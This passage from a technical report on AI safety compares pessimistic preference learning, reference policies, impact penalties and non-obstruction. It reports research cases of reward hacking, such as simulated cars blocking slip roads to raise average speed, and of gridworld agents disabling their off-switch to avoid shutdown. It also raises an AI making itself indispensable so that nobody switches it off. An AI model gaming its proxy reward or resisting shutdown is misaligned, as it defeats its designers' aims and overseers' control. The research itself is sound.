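−β log E[exp(−R/β)]

where E averages over the reward models and β is a positive number, here 1. They derive it by imagining an adversary that makes low rewards more likely, at a cost that β sets. As β approaches 0 the formula gives the minimum, and as β grows it approaches the average. At β = 10, Y wins before and after the addition. But for any β, a large enough constant makes X win, because model 2 then has almost no effect on the ranking and model 1 decides it.

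For small ensembles, Hahami and colleagues recommend an approximation, the average minus the variance divided by 2β. The constant changes this too. With β = 1, it raises X's score from 0 to 2.25 and lowers Y's from 1.19 to −0.31, below either model's score for Y. All these rules except the average require the reward models' levels to be comparable for each prompt, which preference comparisons don't ensure.

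### Subtracting a reference

One remedy is to subtract the value of some reference behaviour under each hypothesis. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, do this for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They collect every list of weights *w* that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best-fitting one, and judge a policy by

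min over w of w·(φ(π) − v)

where φ(π) is the average feature list of the policy's responses over all prompts and *v* is a fixed reference vector.

Their example has one prompt and two responses, with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same for both, so its weight can't be learned from comparing them. Without *v*, that unknown weight affects both scores, and the allowance for uncertainty can become arbitrarily large. If *v* is the feature list of the response (1, 0), subtracting it cancels the shared feature, and the score of (1, 1) depends only on the second feature's weight, which can be learned from comparisons.

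Subtracting a constant vector can change which response has the best worst case over several lists of weights. Zhu and colleagues remark that it doesn't change the resulting policy, which is true for a single list. Suppose there are so few comparisons that the second feature's weight could be anything from −1 to 3. If (1, 0) is the reference, (1, 0) scores 0 and (1, 1) has a worst score of −1, so (1, 0) is chosen. If (1, 1) is the reference, (1, 1) scores 0 and (1, 0) has a worst score of −3, so (1, 1) is chosen. Zhu and colleagues' rule of thumb is to use the most common feature list in the data as the reference, which makes the most common kind of response the fallback.

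They also show why some pessimism helps. In a problem with four possible responses, choosing the one with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. But the pessimistic method's shortfall shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to reward functions of any form, including neural networks, and to whole sequences of actions. Their hypotheses are all the reward functions in a chosen class that make the recorded choices almost as probable as the best-fitting one does. They look for the policy that achieves

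max over π of min over R of [J(π, R) − J(μ, R)]

where J is average reward and μ is a reference distribution over sequences. This is maximin over gains with μ as the default. They recommend taking μ from the data, as the distribution that supplied one side of each comparison. If some available policy behaves like μ, the earlier safety proof applies, and the chosen policy is at least as good as μ under every reward function in the set.

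Zhan and colleagues justify the subtraction by noting that comparisons measure the difference between two sequences' rewards, not the reward of either one. They point out that an earlier method by Ching-An Cheng and colleagues also subtracts a reference policy's value, but to obtain a robustness guarantee. The same subtraction can serve both purposes. The search is computationally hard in general, so in practice Zhan and colleagues replace the limit on the set with a penalty term.

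### One zero per prompt or one for the average

Both of these methods average over prompts before they look for the worst hypothesis. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and a new policy has these gains over the reference policy:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 4 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Hypothesis 2 | −1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Smallest gain | −1 | −1 | 1.5 |

If the developers take the minimum after averaging, the new policy passes with a gain of 1.5. If they take it separately for each prompt, they keep the reference policy on both and lose that gain, like the agent that refused two changes separately when making both would have helped it. One argument for the stricter, per-prompt rule is that a user who only sends prompt 1 gets nothing from the improvement on prompt 2.

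Averaging first also cancels a separate constant for each prompt if both policies face the same mix of prompts, because the average constant is then the same for both. A fixed vector *v* does this only if it matches the average of any features that describe the prompt alone, and the features of one common response may not match that average. Developers who take the minimum prompt by prompt, as with the ensemble above, need a zero for every prompt.

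Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, supply one. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on the fact that the best policy for a reward R, with a penalty β for diverging from the reference policy, satisfies

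R(x, a) = β log [π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)] + β log Z(x)

Here π(a | x) is the probability that the policy gives response *a* to prompt *x*, and Z(x) is the average of exp(R/β) over the reference policy's responses. The term with Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in comparisons. Removing it leaves an implicit reward whose zero lies between the average and the highest reward among the reference policy's responses. This zero depends on how much the rewards vary, so its level can differ between members of an ensemble. For their robot, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues subtracted a log normalising constant similar to the Z(x) term.

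Barla and colleagues split the comparisons into separate subsets and train one policy on each. For each prompt, they centre each policy's implicit reward by subtracting its average over the recorded responses outside that policy's subset. They then score each response by its lowest centred reward. The default for each prompt is therefore the average response in the data.

In the earlier example, suppose half the recorded responses are X and half are Y. After centring, X scores 0.5 under model 1 and −0.75 under model 2, while Y scores −0.5 and 0.75, whether or not we have added 3 to model 2. Y now wins in both cases, because its minimum is −0.5 and X's is −0.75. But a policy that copies the data by giving each response half the time scores −0.625, not zero, because the minimum for X comes from model 2 and the minimum for Y comes from model 1. The robot that found the worst case separately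 at each step could reject its own fallback for the same reason.

The method improved on ordinary direct preference optimisation for language models with 7 billion to 34 billion parameters, but those comparisons test the whole method and don't isolate the effect of centring. Computing the centring average also requires recorded responses to the same prompt, which a new user prompt won't have.

### Reward hacking as doing worse than the reference policy

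A reference policy can also define what counts as failure. Reward hacking happens when a policy scores well on the proxy reward used in training and badly on the true reward. This is hard to define precisely. A proxy that is the negative of the true reward leads to terrible behaviour, but it is not a reasonable proxy to begin with. And a policy can get mediocre results without exploiting anything.

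*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the reference policy to define both proxy rewards and reward hacking. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. In this report's terms, its gain over the default is negative. Neither definition depends on the zero or the unit of the true reward.

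In their traffic simulation, for example, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers, and the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But cars trained on the proxy block the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while drivers waiting to join it never reach their destinations.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true gain. Let *V* be the standard deviation of the true reward under the reference policy, and let *P* be the new policy's gain on the proxy, in standard deviations of the proxy. Then

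true gain / V ≥ (1/r) × [P − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

To find χ², we square the frequency of each situation-action pair under the new policy, divide by its frequency under the reference policy, add up the results and subtract 1. The bound is a reason to train on the proxy minus a multiple of √χ².

The researchers tested this in five environments. Without a penalty, the true reward fell below the reference policy's in all of them. For a language model, it fell from 16.37 to 9.16 without a penalty, but rose to 16.94 with the χ² penalty and 16.81 with the standard one. The reported results for each penalty use the strength that gave the highest true reward, and a developer would not know that strength.

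### Every reward that correlates with the proxy

Liu and colleagues, as described earlier, take the worst case over every reward function with this correlation. In general form, each function has the same mean *M* and standard deviation *V* under the reference policy, and can be written as

R = M + V × [r × proxy + √(1 − r²) × remainder]

The proxy here is standardised to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The remainder is any function with the same mean and standard deviation that is uncorrelated with the proxy.

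The worst remainder for a new policy penalises whatever it does more often than the reference policy, apart from what the proxy already accounts for. Its average under the new policy is −√(χ² − P²), which gives the worst-case formula from the previous section, now with *M* and *V* included:

M + V × [rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)]

The reference policy has no gain on the proxy and no divergence from itself, so P and χ² are both zero and its score is *M*. This also follows from the definition of the set, which gives the reference policy the value *M* under every hypothesis. Choosing the policy with the highest worst-case score is therefore maximin over gains, with *M* added to every policy's score.

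If the true reward is in the set, the policy's true gain is at least *V* times the expression in brackets. Liu and colleagues state this with *V* = 1. For a policy that does better than the reference on the proxy, the bound rises with *r*, so it still holds if the real correlation is higher than the developers assumed but can fail if the correlation is lower.

The expression in brackets is positive exactly when

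P / √χ² > √(1 − r²)

The older bound, from Laidlaw and colleagues, is positive under the same condition, so the two bounds guarantee an improvement for exactly the same policies, but their values differ. In the earlier example with P = 1 and χ² = 2, the older bound is 0.19 and the newer one is 0.20 at r = 0.8. At r = 0.4, they are −0.74 and −0.52.

This condition is hard to meet when the correlation is weak. The ratio on the left cannot exceed 1, and it equals 1 only when the new policy departs from the reference in exact proportion to the proxy. With r = 0.9 the ratio has to exceed 0.44, but with r = 0.3 it has to exceed 0.95. If no available policy meets the condition, the rule keeps the reference policy.

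### Results in five environments

Liu and colleagues retested the penalty method from *Correlated Proxies* in the same environments, with somewhat different scores for the reference policies. In each environment the proxy leaves something out or rewards the wrong thing:

- In traffic control, it uses speed in place of commuting time.
- In pandemic policy, it omits the political cost of lockdowns.
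- In blood glucose control, it counts the cost of treatment instead of the patient's health risk.
- In the tomato grid, it gives a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
- For the language model, it comes from a reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion stands in for the truth.

The researchers set *M* to 0 and *V* to 1, so the reference policy has a worst-case score of 0 in every row below. "Better estimates" means the penalty method with a more accurate estimate of χ².

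| Environment | Assumed r | Penalty method | Penalty, better estimates | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 0.4 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 0.4 | −1.84 | not tested | −0.10 |

The maximin method's lead over the original penalty method is largest in traffic and the pandemic. But its scores are negative in all five environments, so the reference policy does better in the worst case in each of them.

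The results under the true reward look much better:

| Environment | Reference policy | Penalty method | Penalty, better estimates | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 |
| Glucose | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,300 | −48,200 |
| Tomato | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | not tested | 16.32 |

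The maximin policies did better than the reference policy in every environment, although their worst-case scores did not guarantee that they would. The original penalty method did worse than the reference policy in the pandemic environment, which is reward hacking by the definition above, but it earned the highest true reward in three of the other environments.

The improvement also depended heavily on the assumed correlation. In four of the environments, the researchers tried nine values of *r* from 0.1 to 0.9. Only 13 of the 36 resulting maximin policies had a higher true reward than the reference policy, and all 36 had a negative worst-case score. In the traffic environment, only the policies for *r* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.4 beat the reference.

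Excessive caution, to which Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results at low *r*, does not fully explain them. A more cautious agent should stay closer to the reference policy, but at *r* = 0.1 the traffic policy's true reward was −1,428, far below the reference's −1,004. An exact solution could never have a worst-case score below zero, because the reference policy is always available and scores zero. The training process and the estimates of χ² are more likely causes. The researchers estimate χ² by training a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and they acknowledge that in two environments it may have missed rare events.

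Only the version that assumes known features had worst-case scores above zero (0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic). When the researchers tested it with the true reward's features, those scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17, so the guaranteed improvement depended on having the right features.

### Does fixing the mean lose anything?

Fixing *M* and *V* doesn't change the best policy within the set Liu and colleagues consider, and they conclude that it involves no loss of generality. Whether it would change the best policy in a wider set depends on how *M* varies.

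Suppose the reward has two possible shapes, and a new policy gains 2 under one and loses 1 under the other. If *M* = 0 for both, the new policy's worst score is −1 and the reference policy's is 0, so the agent keeps the reference policy. These worst scores don't change if *M* can be either 0 or 10 with either shape. When *M* varies independently of the shape, each policy's worst score combines its worst shape with the lowest *M*, so *M* adds the same amount to every policy's worst score. Independent variation in *V* also leaves the ranking unchanged, because it scales gains and losses without reordering them.

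The result changes if *M* depends on the shape. Suppose *M* is 0 under the shape where the new policy gains 2, and 10 under the shape where it loses 1. The reference policy then scores 0 and 10, and the new policy scores 2 and 9. Ordinary maximin now selects the new policy, although the gains and losses are the same as before.

A reward function that heavily penalises flattery, for example, would give a flattering reference policy a low mean and would also count many changes to that policy as improvements. An agent that compared levels would give this reward function more attention because the reference policy does badly under it. Fixing *M* removes that reason. This is reasonable for rewards learned from comparisons, since comparisons contain no information about levels, but it amounts to choosing the reference policy as the zero point.

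In the version with known features, the weighted sum of features has no constant term to adjust, so requiring its mean under the reference policy to be zero rules out some weightings instead of shifting the sum. The developers could avoid this by first subtracting each feature's average under the reference policy.

### Situations the reference policy never reaches

The hypotheses can assign arbitrarily bad rewards in situations that the reference policy never visits. If a new policy spends any time in those situations, χ² is infinite and the policy's worst case has no lower limit.

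Liu and colleagues exclude these unvisited situations from the worst-case scores above and report separately how often each policy enters them. In traffic, the original penalty method entered them about 0.04% of the time, and the maximin policy never did in the sampled runs. In the tomato grid, the penalty method with better estimates has a higher worst-case score than the maximin policy (−1.09 against −1.37), but it enters unvisited situations about three times as often. If those situations are counted, the maximin policy has the better worst case only if the reward in them could be lower than about −13,500, measured in standard deviations of the true reward under the reference policy. Judging whether that is plausible requires knowledge of those situations, which data from the reference policy can't provide.

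### Limiting distance and limiting loss

The standard penalty in training from human feedback also uses the reference policy, but it doesn't set a zero point. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the new policy and its probability under the reference policy. The penalty is the same under every value hypothesis, so subtracting it can't cancel a constant that differs between them.

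In the earlier example with responses X and Y, we can add a reference policy that gives each response half the time and a KL penalty with coefficient 1. To get the best policy, we multiply each response's reference probability by the exponential of its minimum score, then rescale the results to add up to 1. This policy gives Y 73% of the time with the original scores, and 27% of the time after we add 3 to model 2's scores. The penalty makes the switch less abrupt, but adding an arbitrary constant still changes which response is more common.

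A small distance from the reference policy doesn't guarantee a small loss, either. If a response's probability rises from one in a million under the reference policy to one in ten, this adds only about 1.15 to the KL divergence, however harmful the response is. Conversely, a policy that rewords every answer without changing its quality could be very far from the reference policy without any loss.

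Distance does limit loss if we restrict the hypotheses. The worst-case formula bounds the loss by a multiple of √(χ² − P²), because every hypothesis has the same spread under the reference policy. In the example above, the newly common response adds about 10,000 to χ², so that measure is far more sensitive to it. But the restriction gives the policy that only rewords its answers a negative worst-case score, because that policy gains nothing on the proxy and the set includes reward functions that penalise the new wording.

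What the penalty measures matters as much as its formula. The KL penalty usually compares the probabilities of actions, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no such penalty can guarantee a minimum gain in tasks with many steps. In their glucose simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. At its best setting, the KL penalty on actions gave a true reward of −73,400, slightly worse than the reference policy's −72,600. The χ² penalty on situations and actions together gave −47,600. For a chatbot that writes a single response to each prompt, comparing actions alone is equivalent to comparing situations and actions together, but the two measures differ once a model acts over many turns or uses tools.

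## Impact penalties and the requirement to obstruct no goal

An impact penalty measures what a policy does to the world, or to what anyone can still achieve in it, whereas a penalty for diverging from a reference policy measures how differently the new policy behaves. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a room quickly, with a vase on the shortest path. If the reward covers only speed, the robot breaks the vase. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but could never list everything else worth leaving intact. An impact penalty instead deducts reward for any departure from a default, such as the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing.

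### Relative reachability

In this method, the agent receives its task reward minus β times *d* at each step, where *d* measures the departure from the default and β sets the weight of that departure. The method uses a deduction instead of a ban because some tasks require irreversible changes. For example, a robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, and the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty.

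A simple choice for *d* is how hard it is for the agent to get back to the default state. But then breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred, because the agent can't undo either. Relative reachability counts lost options instead. Let R(x; y) be how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*, defined as the expected value of γ to the power *N* on the best route, where *N* is the number of steps and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. Then

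d = average over all states s of max(R(default; s) − R(current; s), 0)

In one test, a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. Pushing the box into a corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable. Pushing it sideways is also irreversible but rules out fewer states, so the penalty is lower and the agent chooses this option even though the route is slightly longer. Because the penalty takes a maximum with zero, an agent that becomes able to reach more states is neither penalized nor rewarded for it.

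### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, extend the idea from reaching states to pursuing goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could expect to collect if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. This is the goal's attainable value. The penalty compares each action with a no-op, which means doing nothing for one step:

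Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is the task reward and λ sets the agent's caution. The reasoning is that a serious accident tends to get in the way of many goals at once. Spilt paint makes it harder to achieve anything that needs a clean factory floor. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many unrelated goals will therefore probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one, once the designers have noticed their mistake and corrected the reward.

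Adding a constant *b* to an auxiliary reward at every step adds b/(1 − γ) to both attainable values, so it cancels in the penalty just as it does in a gain over the default. But it can still change the scaled penalty. Turner and colleagues suggest dividing by either the penalty for some mild action, which doesn't depend on *b*, or the sum of all the attainable values after a no-op, which does. Suppose the only auxiliary goal has an attainable value of 100 after a no-op and 90 after some action, so the penalty divided by the sum is 0.1. With γ = 0.996, adding 1 to the reward at every step adds 250 to both values. The difference is still 10, but the sum is now 350, so the scaled penalty falls below 0.03. The experiments used the sum, with random rewards between 0 and 1. The same agent would have been less cautious at the same λ if the rewards had run from 1 to 2.

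The sum also determines when the agent leaves its task unfinished. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which every attainable value is zero, so the penalty equals the scale. If reaching the goal is worth 1, the agent scores 1 − λ for doing so, and it never finishes when λ is above 1.

### Why the penalty counts gains

Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to achieve things, because an agent could gain ability by preventing its own shutdown. Suppose the agent predicts that people will switch it off if it does nothing. It can achieve nothing once it is off, so disabling the switch raises its attainable value for almost every goal. If only losses were penalised, the agent could disable the switch without penalty.

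They tested this in five small gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid. The "losses only" version of their method penalizes losses but not gains.

| Side effect | No penalty | Relative reachability | Losses only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedging a crate in a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling the off-switch | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
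| Saving a vase, then letting it break | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Both methods that penalise only losses disabled the off-switch. Relative reachability's other failure came from its choice of default, which the next section discusses.

The agents in the last three columns planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid. A version that learned by trial and error also disabled the switch, because a one-step comparison misses delayed effects. For example, an auxiliary goal might give a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, again with γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch now gives an attainable value of 250. Doing nothing gives 249, since the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1, although shutdown would lower the attainable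 value by 250. The planning agents avoided the problem by comparing the two choices after several more steps of doing nothing.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential early agenda for the field, supports penalising only losses. It remarks that "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." It also argues for general caution because the world is already fairly good by people's standards, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. This argument supports caution about changes that might be good or bad, but not about changes that are improvements under every hypothesis.

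### SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved from grids with dozens of states to SafeLife, a game with billions. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for creating grey cells or removing red ones. The researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green patterns, which its reward ignores. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network generated from the agent's random exploration. They compared the penalized agent with one trained without a penalty using PPO, a standard learning algorithm.

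| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Create grey cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

An agent with a cruder penalty, for any cell that differed from its starting state, caused fewer side effects in the second and third tasks but earned less reward. In the last task, where the grid changes by itself, it usually earned none. A much larger λ made the agent using attainable utility preservation stop moving.

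The researchers suspect that one goal was enough because the attainable values of most goals rise and fall together. The results fit that explanation, but the experiments measured only effects on green patterns and tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on.

### The penalties and maximin over gains

Krakovna and colleagues point out that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation have the same general form. Each adds up differences in value between the default and the current state. Whether to count only losses or all changes is a separate choice from what the values measure. We can therefore apply both ways of counting to the gains over Stay in the running example. The last row adds an option, F, that reverses B's gains.

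| Option | Gains over Stay | Mean absolute change | Mean loss | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20, −5 | 12.5 | 2.5 | −5 |
| B | 4, 3 | 3.5 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 2, 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| F | −4, −3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | −4 |

A two-sided penalty, which uses the mean absolute change, treats B and F alike, although B is better than Stay under both hypotheses and F is worse under both. It also penalises A mostly for its gain of 20. If the task reward is 2 for B and 0 for Stay, and λ is 1, then B scores −1.5 with the two-sided penalty and the agent stays. With a one-sided penalty, which uses the mean loss, B scores 2 and the agent takes it. Neither penalty can give the agent a reason to leave the default. Maximin over gains can, because it counts B's benefits in B's favour, so it selects B even without a task reward.

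The mean loss is zero for exactly the options that pass the no-loss test, so a one-sided penalty with a large enough weight rules out every other option. At ordinary weights, the agent can accept a loss in exchange for task reward, and A becomes acceptable once its task reward exceeds 2.5. Averaging also reduces the influence of a single dissenting hypothesis. If we add 98 hypotheses under which A changes nothing, its mean loss drops to 0.05 while its smallest gain is still −5. An impact penalty is therefore less likely than maximin over gains to leave an agent stuck because of one unusual hypothesis, but it also protects less against losses under that hypothesis.

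### Ability and value

The comparison treats the auxiliary goals as value hypotheses, but they don't have to be. Turner and his colleagues report that their method tends to preserve the agent's ability to pursue the correct reward even when the auxiliary set doesn't contain it. In the 2020 paper, they contrast their method with choosing the option with the best worst case over a set of feasible reward functions, because they don't assume that a designer can specify such a set.

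This removes a demanding requirement, but it also removes the protection that maximin over gains guarantees to every hypothesis on the list. Attainable utility preservation protects the right values only to the extent that satisfying them correlates with the agent's ability to pursue arbitrary goals. A robot that reads someone's private letters and puts them back has hardly changed what it can achieve, so its penalty is close to zero, yet many people would object.

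Attainable value also measures what the agent could achieve, whether or not it does. If a robot acquires a million pounds, its attainable value rises for nearly every goal, including opposite ones, even if it will spend the money badly. Under a value hypothesis, the worth of the robot's action depends only on its actual results. This difference makes the two-sided penalty more reasonable than the running example suggests. A gain of 4 under a value hypothesis is a benefit by that hypothesis's standards, whereas a gain in the agent's own ability benefits nobody by itself and can make the agent harder to stop.

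Maximin over gains also differs from research on side effects in using the default to judge performance. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), research on side effects uses its baseline to measure impact and constrain behaviour, not as a reference value for judging performance.

### Counting effects on other people

In a review of the field, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, found the early results promising for some types of side effect, with important problems still unsolved. One line of later work replaces the agent's own abilities with other people's interests. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give the agent a probability distribution over value functions that other people might have. When the agent finishes, its reward includes one of three summaries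 of how good the final state is for them: the average value, the lowest value, or the average of

min(V(final state), V(initial state))

The last summary penalises losses and ignores gains. With the original scores, equal weights and Stay as the initial state, Stay, B and C each score 30 and A scores 27.5, which is 30 minus its mean loss. Subtracting 50 from every value under hypothesis 2 lowers all four scores by 25 and keeps their order. Using the lowest value as the summary is ordinary maximin, so such a subtraction can change the order.

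Alamdari and colleagues warn that an agent using the last summary may still do harm if it does just enough good to make up for it. This can happen within a single value function. If the function adds up several people's interests, a benefit to one can cancel an injury to another.

*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same three summaries to serving people with differing values, such as students who share a kitchen with a robot chef. In one example where gains count, Alice loses 20 if anyone walks on her flowers. An agent that gives her interests the same weight as its own walks around the garden. If it gives them ten times the weight, it loses 50 by building a fence, and a third person, Bob, has to take a longer route.

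Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, combine a penalty on losses with a reward for helping. The penalty is the average loss, over random goals, in what the agent itself could achieve compared with doing nothing. A separate term applies the agent's own estimates to another person's position, rewarding benefits to that person and penalising harm. The agent acts in a grid based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. During training the agent sometimes gets stuck in a vat and learns that it can achieve little from inside one, and it applies this estimate to the child.

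When nobody was trapped, the penalty raised the share of vats left intact from 4% to over 99%. When someone was trapped in a vat on the agent's shortest route, an agent with only a task reward freed them 99% of the time, because it smashed its way through. Adding the penalty cut the rescue rate to 0.3%. Adding the term for other people too brought the rate back to almost 100%, even when the rescue required a detour.

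The penalty had this effect because the child stays trapped if the agent does nothing. Smashing the vat counts as a loss, and the rescue earns no credit. Maximin over gains would credit the rescue under any hypothesis on which it is valuable, but would still choose the default if an intact vat were better than a rescued child under even one hypothesis. Tong and colleagues avoid this by weighing the two terms against each other, which requires an exchange rate between damage and rescue.

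Penalising only harm can also reduce harmless help. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do favours for one another, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. In cases designed to tempt them to do such harm, penalising harm to the absent team cut the share of favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%.

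Two-sided penalties are also still in use. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, designs an AI that people can correct and shut down, and ranks a two-sided penalty fourth among its five objectives, below truthfulness and above the task itself. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace attainable values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller AI models, and adjust the penalty's weight according to how often harm occurs.

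### Non-obstruction

In 2020 Alexander Turner, who led the work on attainable utility preservation, proposed a condition that is much closer to maximin over gains. It concerns what people can achieve, not what the agent can. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals *S* if

V_P(AI on) ≥ V_P(AI off) for every goal P in S

Here V_P is how well people would achieve goal *P* if they had that goal and pursued it as they actually would. Turning the AI on must not lower V_P for any goal *P* in the set.

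The requirement to obstruct no goal is the no-loss test, with the AI's policy as the option, the goals as hypotheses and leaving the AI off as the default. It counts only losses and doesn't average them. It also doesn't rank the policies that pass, which include doing nothing.

No option is a gain under both of two opposed hypotheses, but an AI can help with two opposed goals, because people can respond to it differently depending on which goal they have. Suppose people can raise or lower a building's temperature by 2 degrees. If an AI gives them equipment that can change it by 5 degrees either way, they can achieve 3 degrees more whether they want the building warmer or cooler. If the AI instead heats the building by 5 degrees and won't let them change it, it helps the first goal by 3 degrees and sets back the second by 7. Turner's own example is an AI that gives people a lot of money and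 shuts itself off.

Turner proposed the condition to explain why people would want a corrigible AI, meaning one that lets them correct it and doesn't manipulate them. He argues that people don't know exactly which goal is right, and a corrigible AI leaves them able to pursue whichever goal turns out to be right. The set *S* should therefore be broad, but it can't include every goal, since turning on any AI obstructs the goal of never turning one on.

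*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) uses non-obstruction as a formal definition of human control over an AI that people may want to shut down. Carey and Everitt prove that an AI preserves this control and benefits the person if it meets three conditions: it shuts down on request, it ensures that the person makes the request whenever stopping would be better than continuing, and it can always stop without doing harm. Without the last condition, an AI could make itself so indispensable that nobody had reason to switch it off. Harm and benefit are defined relative to a neutral utility of zero, and Carey and Everitt note that one can shift any utility function to put zero at the required level. If an agent has several hypotheses about the person's values, someone has to choose that level for each hypothesis.

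### Objections to non-obstruction

A published critique argues that leaving the AI off is a bad default because, without the AI, people may aim at the wrong target. The critic imagines people who build some other powerful system and mistakenly lock the world into a utopia for enthusiasts of 1980s hairstyles, which is ideal for one goal and poor for most others. If that goal is in the set, a non-obstructive AI must do at least as well under it as the mistake would have, so it can't simply steer people away from the mistake. It would have to reject a policy that loses 1 under that goal and gains 10 under every other, just as the agent in the running example refused A.

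The same problem can keep the AI from sharing what it knows. Suppose people can't yet tell whether they want *P* or *Q*, and their current plan achieves 100 for *Q* and 40 for *P*. The AI knows a plan that would achieve 99 for *Q* and 90 for *P*. Almost anyone in their position would want to hear about it, but telling them would lower the result by 1 if *Q* is what they want, so the AI has to keep quiet.

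Turner doubted that people's abilities are so uneven across goals. He also replied that non-obstruction is a way of understanding what makes an AI safe, not a rule for an AI to follow when it chooses a policy. But he and the critic agreed that the problem was real and that allowing a small margin would deal with the likely cases. For example, the requirement might be that, for each goal, people can achieve at least 98% as much with the AI on as they could without it.

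A percentage margin, however, makes the choice depend on shifts again. In the example, 99 is more than 98% of 100, so the AI can speak. If we subtract 90 from every value under *Q*, the same two outcomes are worth 9 and 10, and the AI has to keep quiet again because 9 is only 90% of 10. The looser floor described earlier, which limits each loss to a fraction of the largest available gain, doesn't depend on shifts. But if the current plan is the best one for *Q*, no gain is available, so the floor allows no loss. The margin would need another reference point, such as the worst outcome for *Q*.

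Another objection concerns how capable and well informed the calculation assumes people to be. If it assumes they are better at pursuing their goals than they are, an AI could meet the requirement by helping people who make no mistakes and ruining everyone else. Even Turner's gift of money could backfire if someone's software had a hidden bug that made it pursue the opposite of their goal. If the calculation takes people as they are, their ignorance becomes part of the default, which is why the AI had to keep quiet about the better plan. The critic suggested comparing the AI with a world in which it is off but people know everything it knows, but later doubted this too, because it again assumes unrealistic competence.

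Turner answered that he had in mind people who pursue their goals reasonably well, and that being able to correct an AI wouldn't save people who pursue their goals badly. This is a fair defence of non-obstruction as an explanation of why corrigibility is useful, but it leaves open how much competence to assume. Each assumption gives every goal a different zero point.

The default also becomes unstable when there are several AIs. If people who left one AI off would turn on another that destroys the world, the first AI passes the test even if it destroys the world itself. If they would turn on a nearly identical AI, the two outcomes barely differ, whatever the AIs do. Turner addresses this by imagining people pursuing their goals by their own efforts for a limited time, such as a month, so the default is no longer a prediction of what would happen without the AI.

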